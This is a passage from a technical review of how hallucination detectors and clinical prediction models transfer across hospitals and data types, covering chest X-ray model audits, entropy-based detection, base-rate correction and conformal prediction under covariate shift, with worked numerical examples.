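| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
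| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version ranked patients better than the old one at every site, but no single threshold would have worked everywhere. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Each of the four sites had also fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, which may explain some of the spread in thresholds. We therefore can't tell from these results how a completely frozen model would have done.

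*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the sepsis model without local fine-tuning at three hospitals near Boston, using a threshold of 25. When each hospital stay was judged by its highest relevant score, AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. When the predictions were judged hour by hour, AUROC was 0.62 and about 4% were right.

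Results for hallucination detectors also depend on the unit of text being scored. CHECK, for example, was much better at ranking whole paragraphs than single claims. If one hospital reports results per document and another per statement, the difference between their results may not measure transfer at all.

### The model's errors and the detector's errors

When a hospital installs a report-writing model together with a detector, the accuracy of either can change. Suppose that at the original hospital 10% of statements are hallucinations, and the detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of correct statements. The table compares a new hospital where only the model gets worse with one where only the detector does:

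| | Original hospital | Model hallucinates in 30% of statements | Detector catches only 40% of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements flagged | 17% | 31% | 13% |
| Flagged statements that are hallucinations | 47% | 77% | 31% |
| Unflagged statements that are hallucinations | 2% | 9% | 7% |

In the middle column, the detector works as well as before, and its AUROC need not change. In the last column, the number of warnings falls, and the hospital might conclude that the model had improved. The hospital could find the real cause only by having people check a sample of statements, including some that the detector did not flag.

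Most research on moving a model between hospitals, like most comparisons of imaging types, measures only the model's errors. It can show how much the base rate of errors is likely to change, but not whether a detector still works.

### An audit at three institutions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, made the most detailed comparison so far of one set of models at several hospitals. They asked MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B and LLaVA-Med 7B whether each of six findings was present, using three public collections of chest X-rays:

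| Data set | Patients | Labels extracted automatically from | Studies evaluated | Share of labels that are positive, by finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | US academic hospital, intensive care | English reports | 3,066 | 19–97% |
| OpenI | US research hospital, outpatients | English reports | 3,851 | 0.4–9.7% |
| PadChest | Spanish regional hospital | Spanish reports | 4,998 | 0.1–9.3% |

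The researchers questioned the models in two formats. In the narrative format, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med generated text indicating whether each finding was present or absent, and software extracted the verdicts. CheXagent instead gave its verdicts through its own yes-or-no interface. In the binary format, all three models answered a separate question about each finding with a single token. Together, the two formats produced more than 345,000 judgments.

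A false positive here is a finding that the model reports but the label marks as absent. In the narrative format, CheXagent's false-positive rate for atelectasis (a partial collapse of lung tissue) was 0.556 higher at MIMIC-CXR than at OpenI (95% confidence interval 0.395 to 0.714). The gap was 0.262 for edema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.175 for pleural effusion. MedGemma's gap for atelectasis was 0.261 (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.487), but one site had only 18 X-rays without atelectasis.

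Two models, six findings and three pairs of hospitals gave 36 comparisons for each type of error. After correction for multiple testing, 23 of the differences in false-positive rate and 24 of the differences in false-negative rate were significant. Yu and colleagues left LLaVA-Med out of these comparisons because it gave the same answer for every image.

The false negatives were more extreme. On PadChest, MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 narrative judgments. CheXagent missed every positive case for five of the six findings and 89% of the cases of an enlarged heart. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent's false-negative rates were between 8% and 44%.

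A hospital could easily mistake MedGemma's lack of reported findings for accuracy. Each finding was present in at most 9.3% of the PadChest images, so a model that always answers "absent" would match more than 90% of the labels for each finding. A detector that checks only reported abnormalities would flag nothing, even though the model would have missed every patient who had one. A detector for this setting must also check statements that a finding is absent, as CLEAR does.

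Disease rates also affect the share of a model's positive statements that are wrong, even if its false-positive rate is constant. Suppose a model detects 80% of effusions and wrongly reports effusions in 5% of patients without them. About 6% of the effusions it reports are false if half of the patients have one, compared with 54% if only 5% do. If a detector were moved from intensive care to an outpatient clinic, the base rate of false statements would therefore be very different, even if the model interpreted each image as well as before.

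### Estimating reliability from local labels

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a hospital could measure a model's reliability for itself with 25 to 200 labelled judgments. They divided the judgments into cells by hospital, finding and verdict, so "effusion present" and "effusion absent" fall into different cells. With six findings and two verdicts, 200 judgments average about 17 per cell, with far fewer for rare verdicts.

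One of their methods, the Beta-Binomial estimator, supplements these small counts with information from all the cells, most of it from the other hospitals. If the model was right in *yⱼ* of the *nⱼ* labelled judgments in cell *j*, its estimated reliability there is

$$\frac{y_j + mk}{n_j + k}, \qquad \text{with } k = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

Here *m* is the average agreement with the labels over all cells, and *v* is the variance between cells. The result, *k*, acts as a number of imaginary extra labels, and the researchers keep it at 1 or above. When cells differ greatly, *k* is small and the local labels count for more.

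For example, suppose average agreement is 0.80 and the variance is 0.04. Then *k* is 0.16 ÷ 0.04 − 1, or 3. If the new hospital has labelled ten "effusion present" judgments and four were right, the estimate is (4 + 0.8 × 3) ÷ (10 + 3), or 0.49. This is higher than the raw proportion of 0.40 because of the information from other cells. With 40 right out of 100, the estimate would be 0.41, and with no labels it would be 0.80.

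Other methods fitted one statistical model to all the hospitals together. The researchers also tried an adaptive procedure, which chose a method for each hospital according to how well the methods had done in trial runs at the other two. They measured performance with the Brier score, where lower is better:

| Method | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Same average reliability for every judgment | 0.1177 |
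| Adaptive selection | 0.1083 |
| Logistic model fitted only to local labels | 0.0855 |
| Beta-Binomial estimator | 0.0853 |
| Best method in each case, chosen with hindsight | 0.0799 |

Adaptive selection did worse than always using either simple method. The trial runs were a poor test because each could draw on only one other hospital, while the real estimates drew on two. These results come from only three hospitals, so they do not rule out that adaptive selection could work with more.

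The difference between the two best methods is too small to matter. When Yu and colleagues reran the logistic models with a newer version of the same software, some calibration errors changed by up to 0.23. Much of the Beta-Binomial estimator's advantage over models fitted to all the hospitals came from MIMIC-CXR alone.

The evidence for collecting local labels is stronger than the evidence for any one method. In the hardest case, MedGemma at MIMIC-CXR, a hospital relying on the figure from the other hospitals would have expected 97.0% agreement with the labels and got 60.2%. With 200 local labels, the Beta-Binomial estimator had a calibration error of 0.078, compared with 0.366 for giving every judgment the same average reliability.

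The estimator was also overconfident. For each cell, the researchers computed a 95% interval for the number of further judgments that would be right. The intervals contained the true number 87.0% of the time overall, 78.2% at MIMIC-CXR and 96.6% at PadChest. They are probably too narrow where a hospital differs most from the others because the formula treats *m* and *k* as known, although both are estimated from a few hospitals.

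None of these methods can flag an individual error, because every "effusion present" verdict at a hospital gets the same score. To rank those verdicts, a detector needs information about each case. In the binary format, the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens predicted whether a judgment was right with an AUROC of 0.796 for MedGemma and 0.743 for CheXagent. These are overall figures, so they may partly reflect differences between hospitals or findings.

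### Predictive entropy from MIMIC-CXR to PadChest

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested an entropy-based detector on images from two hospitals. They fine-tuned part of MedGemma-4B on 2,000 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images, then tested it on 196 other questions from MIMIC-CXR and 861 from PadChest. The margin, *z*, is the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". The probability of "yes" is σ(*z*), and the detector computes the entropy of the two possible answers. With natural logarithms, a margin of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.19, while a margin of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 and an entropy of 0.66. When the margin is close to zero, a slight change in the question can change the answer.

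The researchers therefore asked each question in several wordings and recorded whether the answer flipped. Entropy predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.823 on PadChest. Restricting the PadChest test to rewordings that clearly kept the meaning hardly changed the result.

A stable answer can still be wrong, so for hallucinations, detecting errors matters more than measuring stability. On PadChest, entropy from a single run separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.862. Two methods that need more computation did no better. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten runs with small random changes to the fine-tuned weights, scored 0.856, and an ensemble of five separately fine-tuned versions of the model scored 0.751.

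The ensemble had better accuracy and calibration than the single model on MIMIC-CXR, but it failed on PadChest, the data from the new hospital. The accuracy of its five members ranged from 52% to 92% on PadChest, and averaging them gave the worst members the same weight as the best. A hospital that compared the methods on MIMIC-CXR would have chosen the ensemble, even though it was the wrong choice for PadChest.

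In practice, a hospital would let the model answer only when entropy is low. If the model answered only the 80% of PadChest questions with the lowest entropy, its error rate would fall from 8.6% to 3.3%. Sadanandan and Behzadan also chose a threshold on half of the PadChest questions and found that it worked on the other half. This tested the threshold within one hospital, and they recommend setting a new one at each site.

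The study covers one pair of hospitals and only yes-or-no questions. A full radiology report would need a different measure, such as semantic entropy. The MIMIC-CXR test questions were new to the model, but some of the images were not.

### When a ranking outlasts its calibration

Suppose four answers have margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 at the original hospital, and sharper images at a new hospital double every margin without making the answers more accurate. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC does not change. But the model's confidence in the last answer rises from 95% to 99.8%, and calibration gets worse.

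Temperature scaling can correct this kind of shift by dividing every margin by a constant *T*, which must be fitted on labelled data. In the example, a *T* of 2 restores the original probabilities. On PadChest, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Sadanandan and Behzadan's model from 0.111 to 0.036.

The repair does not work if the new hospital's images shift every margin in the same direction. Suppose one answer is a confident "no" with a margin of −2 and another is a less confident "yes" with a margin of 0.5. If the new images add 1.5 to both, the margins become −0.5 and 2. The "yes" now looks more confident than the "no", and no choice of *T* can restore the original order.

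Zech and colleagues' results show that ranking and calibration can fail to very different degrees. When they tested the NIH network on Mount Sinai data, AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.750 to 0.695. The calibration slope, which is 1 for well-calibrated predictions, was 10.4. When they tested the Mount Sinai network on NIH data, the slope was 0.047.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's main result is weaker evidence on this point, because calibration error barely changed, from 0.109 at MIMIC-CXR to 0.111 at PadChest. The model was also more accurate at the new hospital (91.4% compared with 80.6%), so the move was not obviously difficult for it.

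Their experiments also include a case in which ranking answers by confidence seems to have failed. They fine-tuned a version of MedGemma in all 34 layers instead of five, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% at MIMIC-CXR to 66.2% at PadChest. One way to judge a ranking is to add answers one at a time, starting with the most confident, and average the error rates after each addition. A random order would give about the overall error rate, which was 0.338 at PadChest. The confidence ranking gave 0.362, so it was no use for choosing which answers to trust. At MIMIC-CXR, it gave 0.065, far below the overall error rate of 0.158. Whether a confidence ranking still works at a new hospital can thus depend on how developers fine-tuned the model, even with the same base model and the same two hospitals.

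### Labels, patients and prompts

Hospitals also differ in how their data sets define a correct answer. In Zech and colleagues' study, the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that even within one health system, the definition of sepsis substantially changes how well a model seems to predict it.

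Differences in labelling may explain much of the contrast between MIMIC-CXR and the other data sets in Yu and colleagues' audit. The software that labelled MIMIC-CXR gives no definite label to a finding that the report does not mention, and the researchers excluded such cases. This left 3,912 of MedGemma's 18,547 judgments on MIMIC-CXR, while every judgment on OpenI and PadChest had a definite label. Radiologists are more likely to mention a finding when it is present, which would help explain why up to 97% of the remaining MIMIC-CXR labels for a given finding were positive. A model that usually answers "absent" would then agree with far fewer labels on MIMIC-CXR, even if it interpreted the images equally well everywhere.

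The exclusions could also inflate the gap in atelectasis. A radiologist may write "no atelectasis" because something on the image resembled it. If so, the negative cases in MIMIC-CXR are unusually difficult and should produce a higher false-positive rate.

Yu and colleagues argue that labels cannot be the whole explanation, because MedGemma and CheXagent were evaluated against the same labels but did not show the same changes in false-positive rate. Of the 17 differences that were significant for at least one model, only six were significant for both. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model that rarely reports a finding will have few false positives under any labels. The same flaw in the labels can therefore affect two models' rates differently.

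The researchers also had one reader, a doctoral researcher in medical imaging, label 150 of the X-ray studies without seeing the models' outputs. The reader's labels agreed only moderately with those in the data set (Cohen's kappa of 0.502, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had deliberately included many suspected errors in this sample, so agreement on typical cases may be better.

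Unreliable labels can make a detector seem to fail when it has not. Suppose 20% of a model's statements are hallucinations at each of two hospitals, and a detector identifies all of them perfectly. If 2% of the labels at the first hospital and 10% at the second are wrong at random, the detector's measured AUROC will drop from 0.96 at the first to 0.83 at the second. Having the same people relabel a sample from both hospitals would show how much of such a drop is real.

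The patients differ too. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana images came from outpatients. A detector may do worse at a hospital with sicker patients because their images are harder to interpret, and new scanners or better calibration would not fix that.

Changing the wording of the question can affect the results as much as changing the hospital. In the audit, LLaVA-Med's answers included no findings in the narrative format and every finding in the binary format. MedGemma's answers in the two formats agreed 89.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.200 because two unrelated sets of mostly negative answers would agree about 87% of the time by chance. If two hospitals use different prompts, a comparison between them also reflects the difference in prompts.

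Prompts may help explain why MedGemma reported nothing on PadChest images in Yu and colleagues' narrative test, while the untuned model correctly answered 78.7% of Sadanandan and Behzadan's yes-or-no questions on images from the same collection. Image preparation is another possible cause. PadChest stores its X-rays as 16-bit files, and Sadanandan and Behzadan adjusted the brightness range before converting them to the 8-bit format that MedGemma expects. Yu and colleagues did not keep a record of how they prepared theirs. A faulty conversion would not easily explain why MedGemma reported nothing in only one of the two test formats, but it could have made faint findings harder to detect in both.

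## Testing and adapting a detector for a new data type

Moving a detector from X-rays to health records or genomic data changes the type of input, as well as everything that can differ between two hospitals. The three-by-three test described in the opening section would measure the resulting loss in performance by running frozen detectors on every target, with a detector retrained on each target as the ceiling. The test also needs a floor, the score of a trivial rule that uses only the data type or the length of the output.

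### A floor and a ceiling

Vankadaru and colleagues published a matrix of this kind for medical text. They trained a probe on each of four sets of medical questions and tested it on all four. MedMCQA and MedQA contain exam questions. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, in a small version labelled by experts and a large one generated automatically. Averaged over four language models, AUROC was as follows:

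| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, generated | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| MedQA | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| PubMedQA, generated | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Probes average 0.77 on the data set they were trained on (the diagonal) and 0.59 on the others, so a transferred probe keeps about a third of its advantage over guessing. That is a large loss when only the set of medical questions changes and the language model stays the same. The loss also depends on the model. Probes for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.69 on new data sets, while those for PMC-LLaMA-7B averaged 0.50.

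The same paper illustrates why a test needs a floor. Its headline AUROCs appear to pool all four data sets, because the base rates reported with them are those of the four sets combined. Within this pool, the base rates differ enormously. BioMistral-7B, for example, hallucinated on 61% of MedMCQA questions and 4.5% of the generated PubMedQA questions. A rule could therefore score each answer by the base rate of its data set and ignore the model's activations. The published counts imply the following AUROCs for this rule:

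| Model | Data set alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 |

For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the probe performs barely better than a prediction based only on the question's source. Relying on the source is the same kind of shortcut as relying on JSON formatting in RAGTruth, so a transfer test should report results for each target separately.

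Output length is another baseline a detector should beat. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors on general text. On chest X-rays, Wang and Li found that adding the model's stated confidence, the question type and one other feature to length raised AUROC by only 0.015.

One way to control for length is to compare outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides its outputs into four equal groups by character count and reports an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each. The control is weakest in the group of longest outputs, which range from 174 to 854 characters. In the longest tenth of all outputs, AUROC was 0.865, based on only 31 outputs.

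Transfer tests often have too few examples from the target data. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) transferred five published detectors between the six sources in the HaluBench benchmark, which have 138 to 166 test examples each. The 95% interval for AUROC was typically ±0.09, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.72 could easily be noise. The problem is worse when hallucinations are rare. If 3% of statements are hallucinations, a hospital would have to label about 1,700 statements to find 50 hallucinations.

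### When base rates drive the matrix

*HalluScan* transferred thresholds between three subject areas. It used 600 answers from small language models to general questions, none of them medical. For each of six detectors, it chose the threshold with the best F1 in one area and applied it to all three. The table gives the average F1 over the six detectors, with the base rate of each target in brackets. The last row is the F1 of a rule that flags every answer, calculated from the base rates:

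| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense (2.5%) | Open-domain (74%) | Science (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Flagging every answer gives a higher F1 than the detectors do on both the open-domain and science questions. The matrix therefore contains little evidence that the detectors work on either, even though thresholds seem to transfer perfectly between them. *HalluScan* also attributes most of the pattern to base rates. The commonsense column is especially uncertain because only five of its 200 answers were hallucinations.

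Three of the detectors gave correct answers higher risk scores than hallucinations, and *HalluScan* reversed their scores before calculating these results. A reversal that suits one subject may not suit another. For example, one detector, which checks whether the evidence logically implies the answer, had an AUROC of 0.62 on science questions and 0.41 on open-domain questions, so reversing its scores would help only on the open-domain questions.

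An invented example separates the effect of the base rate from the effect of a worse detector. A system writes 1,000 statements, and the detector catches 80% of hallucinations while wrongly flagging 10% of correct statements. In the last column, the detector is only slightly better than chance, catching 55% of hallucinations and wrongly flagging 45% of correct statements.

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 3% | Base rate 3%, failing detector |
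|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 400 | 30 | 30 |
| Hallucinations flagged | 320 | 24 | 16.5 |
| Correct statements flagged | 60 | 97 | 436.5 |
| Precision | 84% | 20% | 3.6% |

Precision falls from 84% to 20% even though the detector is as good as before. It then falls to under 4% because the detector itself gets worse, doing little better than flagging statements at random.

### Correcting for a new base rate

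If only the base rate has changed, a simple formula can correct the detector's probabilities. For a score *p*, a source base rate *π*<sub>s</sub> and a target base rate *π*<sub>t</sub>, the corrected probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi_t/\pi_s}{p\,\pi_t/\pi_s + (1-p)(1-\pi_t)/(1-\pi_s)}$$

If hallucinations make up 40% of the original data and 3% of the new data, correcting for the difference changes a score of 0.80 to 0.16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when a diagnostic model's probabilities should rise because more patients have the disease.

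The formula is exact for perfectly calibrated scores if the change is a pure label shift, the condition stated in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022). In the example, the formula converts the 84% precision at the source into 20%, which is correct for the unchanged detector. It also gives 20% for the failing detector, whose true precision is under 4%, because it does not account for a loss of accuracy. Like other recalibration methods, it leaves the ranking unchanged.

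The hospital also needs to know the target base rate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a way to estimate it from unlabelled outputs. Start with the source base rate, correct every score, take the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeat until it stops changing. An older method uses the detector's error rates at the source:

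$$\pi_t = \frac{\text{share of statements flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

The unchanged detector flags 12.1% of the target statements, so the estimate is (0.121 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 3%, which is correct. The failing detector flags 45.3%, so the hospital would conclude that 50% of its statements were hallucinations and, using the correction formula, that 89% of the warnings were right. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that such methods need a reasonably accurate classifier, an assumption that later papers rarely mention.

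No such correction could repair the model that Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026) describe in *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*. It is designed to detect coronary artery disease in electrocardiograms recorded during exercise. They trained it on 1,000 patients from 2010. On 200 other patients from that year, 79% of its positive predictions and 82% of its negative ones were right. On 92 patients from 2025, the figures were 46% and 49%.

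Of the 2025 patients the model classified as positive, 46% had the disease, compared with 51% of those it classified as negative. A change in base rate would have moved both percentages in the same direction and left the positive group with more disease. The small reversal could be chance, but the model had clearly lost most of its predictive power. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failure to a new referral policy in 2012, which sent patients with subtler signs of disease for the confirmatory test.

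### Questioning the model again

SpikeScore aims to find a signal that stays the same across subjects. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, base it on the idea that a model contradicts itself more often under questioning if its first answer was a hallucination. The method works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. Software asks a series of increasingly challenging follow-up questions, until the model has given 20 answers in total.
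3. A probe, trained on one source data set, scores the hidden states for each answer.
4. The detector finds the sharpest change of direction in the series of scores.

If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the probe's score for answer *k*, then

$$\mathrm{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left|S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}\right|$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 give a SpikeScore of 1.3, while a steady rise through 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gives 0.

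Deng and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested it on six general data sets covering trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics, training on one set and testing on the other five. The table gives the range of average AUROCs over four language models:

| Method | AUROC on data sets not used for training |
|---|---|
| The same probe on the first answer only | 0.57–0.58 |
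| Semantic entropy | 0.62–0.67 |
| ICR Probe, which tracks changes in hidden states between layers | 0.74–0.75 |
| SpikeScore | 0.75–0.79 |

The follow-up questions clearly help the probe. SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe is less convincing, because it was about 0.04 for two of the language models but under 0.01 for the other two.

In another test, the researchers trained the probe on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and applied it to answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. The probe's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.87. However, CoQA was the best training source for all four models in the main test, so a probe trained on another source might have done worse.

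The method also has a mathematical guarantee that AUROC is at least 0.775 if the average SpikeScore of hallucinations is more than twice that of correct answers and the spread of scores is small enough. The researchers checked these conditions on Llama-3.1-8B, but three of that model's six average AUROCs are below 0.775. So the guarantee must fail on some individual target sets, probably because the researchers checked the conditions on a mixture of targets.

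SpikeScore needs no labels from the target, but it needs access to hidden states and 19 extra answers for every answer it checks. None of the tests used medical data or images. A medical model that wrongly reports pneumonia with complete confidence might also repeat the error through all 20 answers, leaving no spike to detect.

### Training for features that do not vary

Developers can also try to remove differences between data types during training. In one common design, a second classifier predicts the data type from the detector's features, and training adjusts the features until the classifier can no longer predict it accurately. This approach usually requires unlabelled examples from the target data type, or several sources that differ in similar ways.

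Matching feature distributions across data types limits a detector's accuracy when base rates differ. If the features have exactly the same distribution in two data types, the detector must flag the same share of statements in both. If 40% of statements are hallucinations in one type and 3% in the other, its error rates on the two types must add up to at least 37 percentage points. For example, a detector that made no errors on the first type would flag 40% of statements in the second, and at least 37% of all statements there would be flagged wrongly.

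The evidence for hallucination detection comes from general text. Deng and colleagues' comparison included PRISM, a method that uses prompts to make hidden states more consistent across topics. With the same type of probe as in the table, PRISM raised average AUROC on new data sets from 0.57–0.58 to 0.70–0.71.

The record on clinical benchmarks is mixed, and it comes from other tasks. Banerjee and colleagues report that leading methods for generalising from a single source failed to do so on photographs of diabetic eye disease, a standard benchmark for these methods. Their alternative combines a neural network with rules from medical experts. They tested it on brain scans from two hospitals, where the task was to find the area in which epileptic seizures begin. Training at one hospital and testing at the other gave these results, averaged over both directions:

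| Method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Best neural network alone | 77.2% |
| Expert rules alone | 78.9% |
| Both combined | 90.2% |

The combination was much better on average, but its accuracy was 90.3% in one direction and 75.0% in the other. The rules also describe where seizure activity appears in the brain, so they would be useless for a medication list. A hallucination detector built this way would need new rules for each data type.

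*Extracting Clinical Information from Unstructured EHRs using Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) examines software that extracts symptoms from clinical notes. Hiding common symptom names during training helped the software work on new kinds of notes, presumably because it had to learn from the surrounding words. Further training on unlabelled notes also helped. A similar step could make a claim checker less dependent on one hospital's vocabulary, but Zhou did not test hallucination detection.

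### Labels from the target and separate detectors

Using labels from the target data requires fewer assumptions about what stays the same. The labels are most useful when a developer can use them to retrain the detector or choose a new threshold. Lee and colleagues' disappointing result with 500 labels suggests that a few hundred may not be enough for an ordinary probe. At a base rate of 3%, 500 labelled statements would contain only about 15 hallucinations. Yu and colleagues' Beta-Binomial estimates need fewer labels but cannot flag individual errors.

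Some detectors may need less retraining data than others. Deng and colleagues trained SpikeScore and the ordinary probe on 10 to 1,000 examples, then tested both on the same data set. SpikeScore came close to its best AUROC with a small fraction of the examples, while the ordinary probe needed far more.

If every data type needs its own labels, a hospital may do better with several detectors and a router that sends each output to the right one. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* concludes that a detector needs new labels and retraining for each new subject. *FlashAttention with Statistics* similarly found that detectors that selected attention heads or a layer on one source did not transfer, although two others, RAUQ and INTRYGUE, did. Fitting the detectors on five sources hardly helped, because each detector still had to use one setting for all sources.

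Routing by data type should be easy in a hospital, where software already identifies files as images, health records or lists of variants. It is harder when one paragraph of a cancer summary mentions a scan, a mutation and a previous drug, because the router would have to route each claim separately. If staff wanted to review the riskiest claims first, the detectors would also need well-calibrated scores, since a score of 0.6 could otherwise mean different risks for imaging and genomic claims.

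*HalluScan* includes a router, but it was designed mainly to save money. The router estimates the risk of each answer and sends 40% of answers to a cheap detector, 25% to a more expensive one and 35% to the best one. *HalluScan* estimates its AUROC at 0.634, compared with 0.688 for always using the best detector. The estimate matches the weighted average of the three detectors' AUROCs:

$$0.40 \times 0.584 + 0.25 \times 0.638 + 0.35 \times 0.688 = 0.634$$

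AUROC does not combine this way, because it also depends on how the scores of different detectors compare. Measuring the routed system's AUROC would require running it on real answers. The saving in computation is more certain, at about three model runs per answer instead of five. Neither figure shows whether a separate detector for each clinical data type would work better than a shared one.

### Conformal prediction under covariate shift

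Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. To catch at least 90% of hallucinations, a developer could collect 99 hallucinated statements, sort their scores from low to high and use the tenth score as the threshold. A new hallucination is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold. This holds even for a poor detector, which gets a low threshold and flags many correct statements.

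The guarantee assumes that the new statements come from the same distribution as the collected ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend it to covariate shift, in which only the distribution of inputs changes. They give each calibration example a weight equal to the ratio of the target density to the source density:

$$w(x) = \frac{q_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

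For example, suppose intensive-care X-rays make up 10% of the source data and 50% of the target data. Statements about them get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, and all other statements get 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold then depends much more on the intensive-care examples. Estimating these weights requires inputs from the new hospital, but no labels.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is

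$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

With ten intensive-care statements and 90 others, the 100 statements provide about as much information as 36 unweighted ones. Very large ratios are a particular problem for theoretical guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is 21 in one region and about 0.99 everywhere else. Any guarantee based on the largest ratio would be as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

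Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights. The intervals were designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the shift, ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time and weighted intervals 90.8%. A hospital would have to estimate the weights, so its results could be worse.

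*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests a related method on hallucination detection in general text. The method uses a classifier to estimate which known group an input comes from and adapts the threshold to the mix of groups. The share of hallucinations caught stayed close to the intended level with or without this step, but varied less when the step was used. Such a method could help when the mix of familiar cases changes, but it is less suited to a data type missing from the calibration data.

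Weighted conformal prediction has a stricter form of the same limitation. If the source contains only X-rays, the source density of a DNA sequence is zero, so the ratio *w* divides by zero no matter how many X-rays there are. As the source density approaches zero, nearly all the weight moves to the new case, and the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that flags everything. The method can therefore work for a new hospital whose X-rays overlap with the old ones, but not for raw input of a new data type.

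### Whether a shared representation solves the problem

A model that reads both images and text produces hidden states for both, so a developer could in principle compute the density ratio on the hidden states instead of the raw inputs.

Ali and colleagues provide the best evidence that such a representation can carry a common signal. They fitted their hallucination-correcting filter on text and applied it to image captions from the same model, Gemma3-4B, which reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 32.8% to 26.6%. They also fitted a filter on image descriptions and applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of text questions about common misconceptions, which raised accuracy on one of its multiple-choice tests from 24.8% to 30.1%. This is stronger evidence than their earlier results because they transferred the fitted filter itself between images and text. But a direction that improves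 average accuracy may still be too weak to identify individual errors.

Sharing hidden states also doesn't guarantee that the data types overlap. A model may place images and text in separate regions, so the source density is still close to zero wherever the target data lies. Even if the regions overlap, the same hidden state could indicate a different risk of hallucination in each data type. Weighted conformal prediction cannot correct for that because it assumes the relation between features and labels stays the same.

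Even a fully shared representation may not be enough for a detector to transfer. In Vankadaru and colleagues' matrix, all four data sets were medical text and each probe stayed with the model it was trained on, yet the probes lost most of their advantage over guessing when the questions changed.

Developers could instead convert every input to text and use a single text checker. This is reasonable for coded tables and lists of variants, which software can write out exactly. For an X-ray, another model would have to describe the image first. If that model missed a collapsed lung, the checker would compare the report with the description and could flag a correct mention of the collapse as a hallucination.
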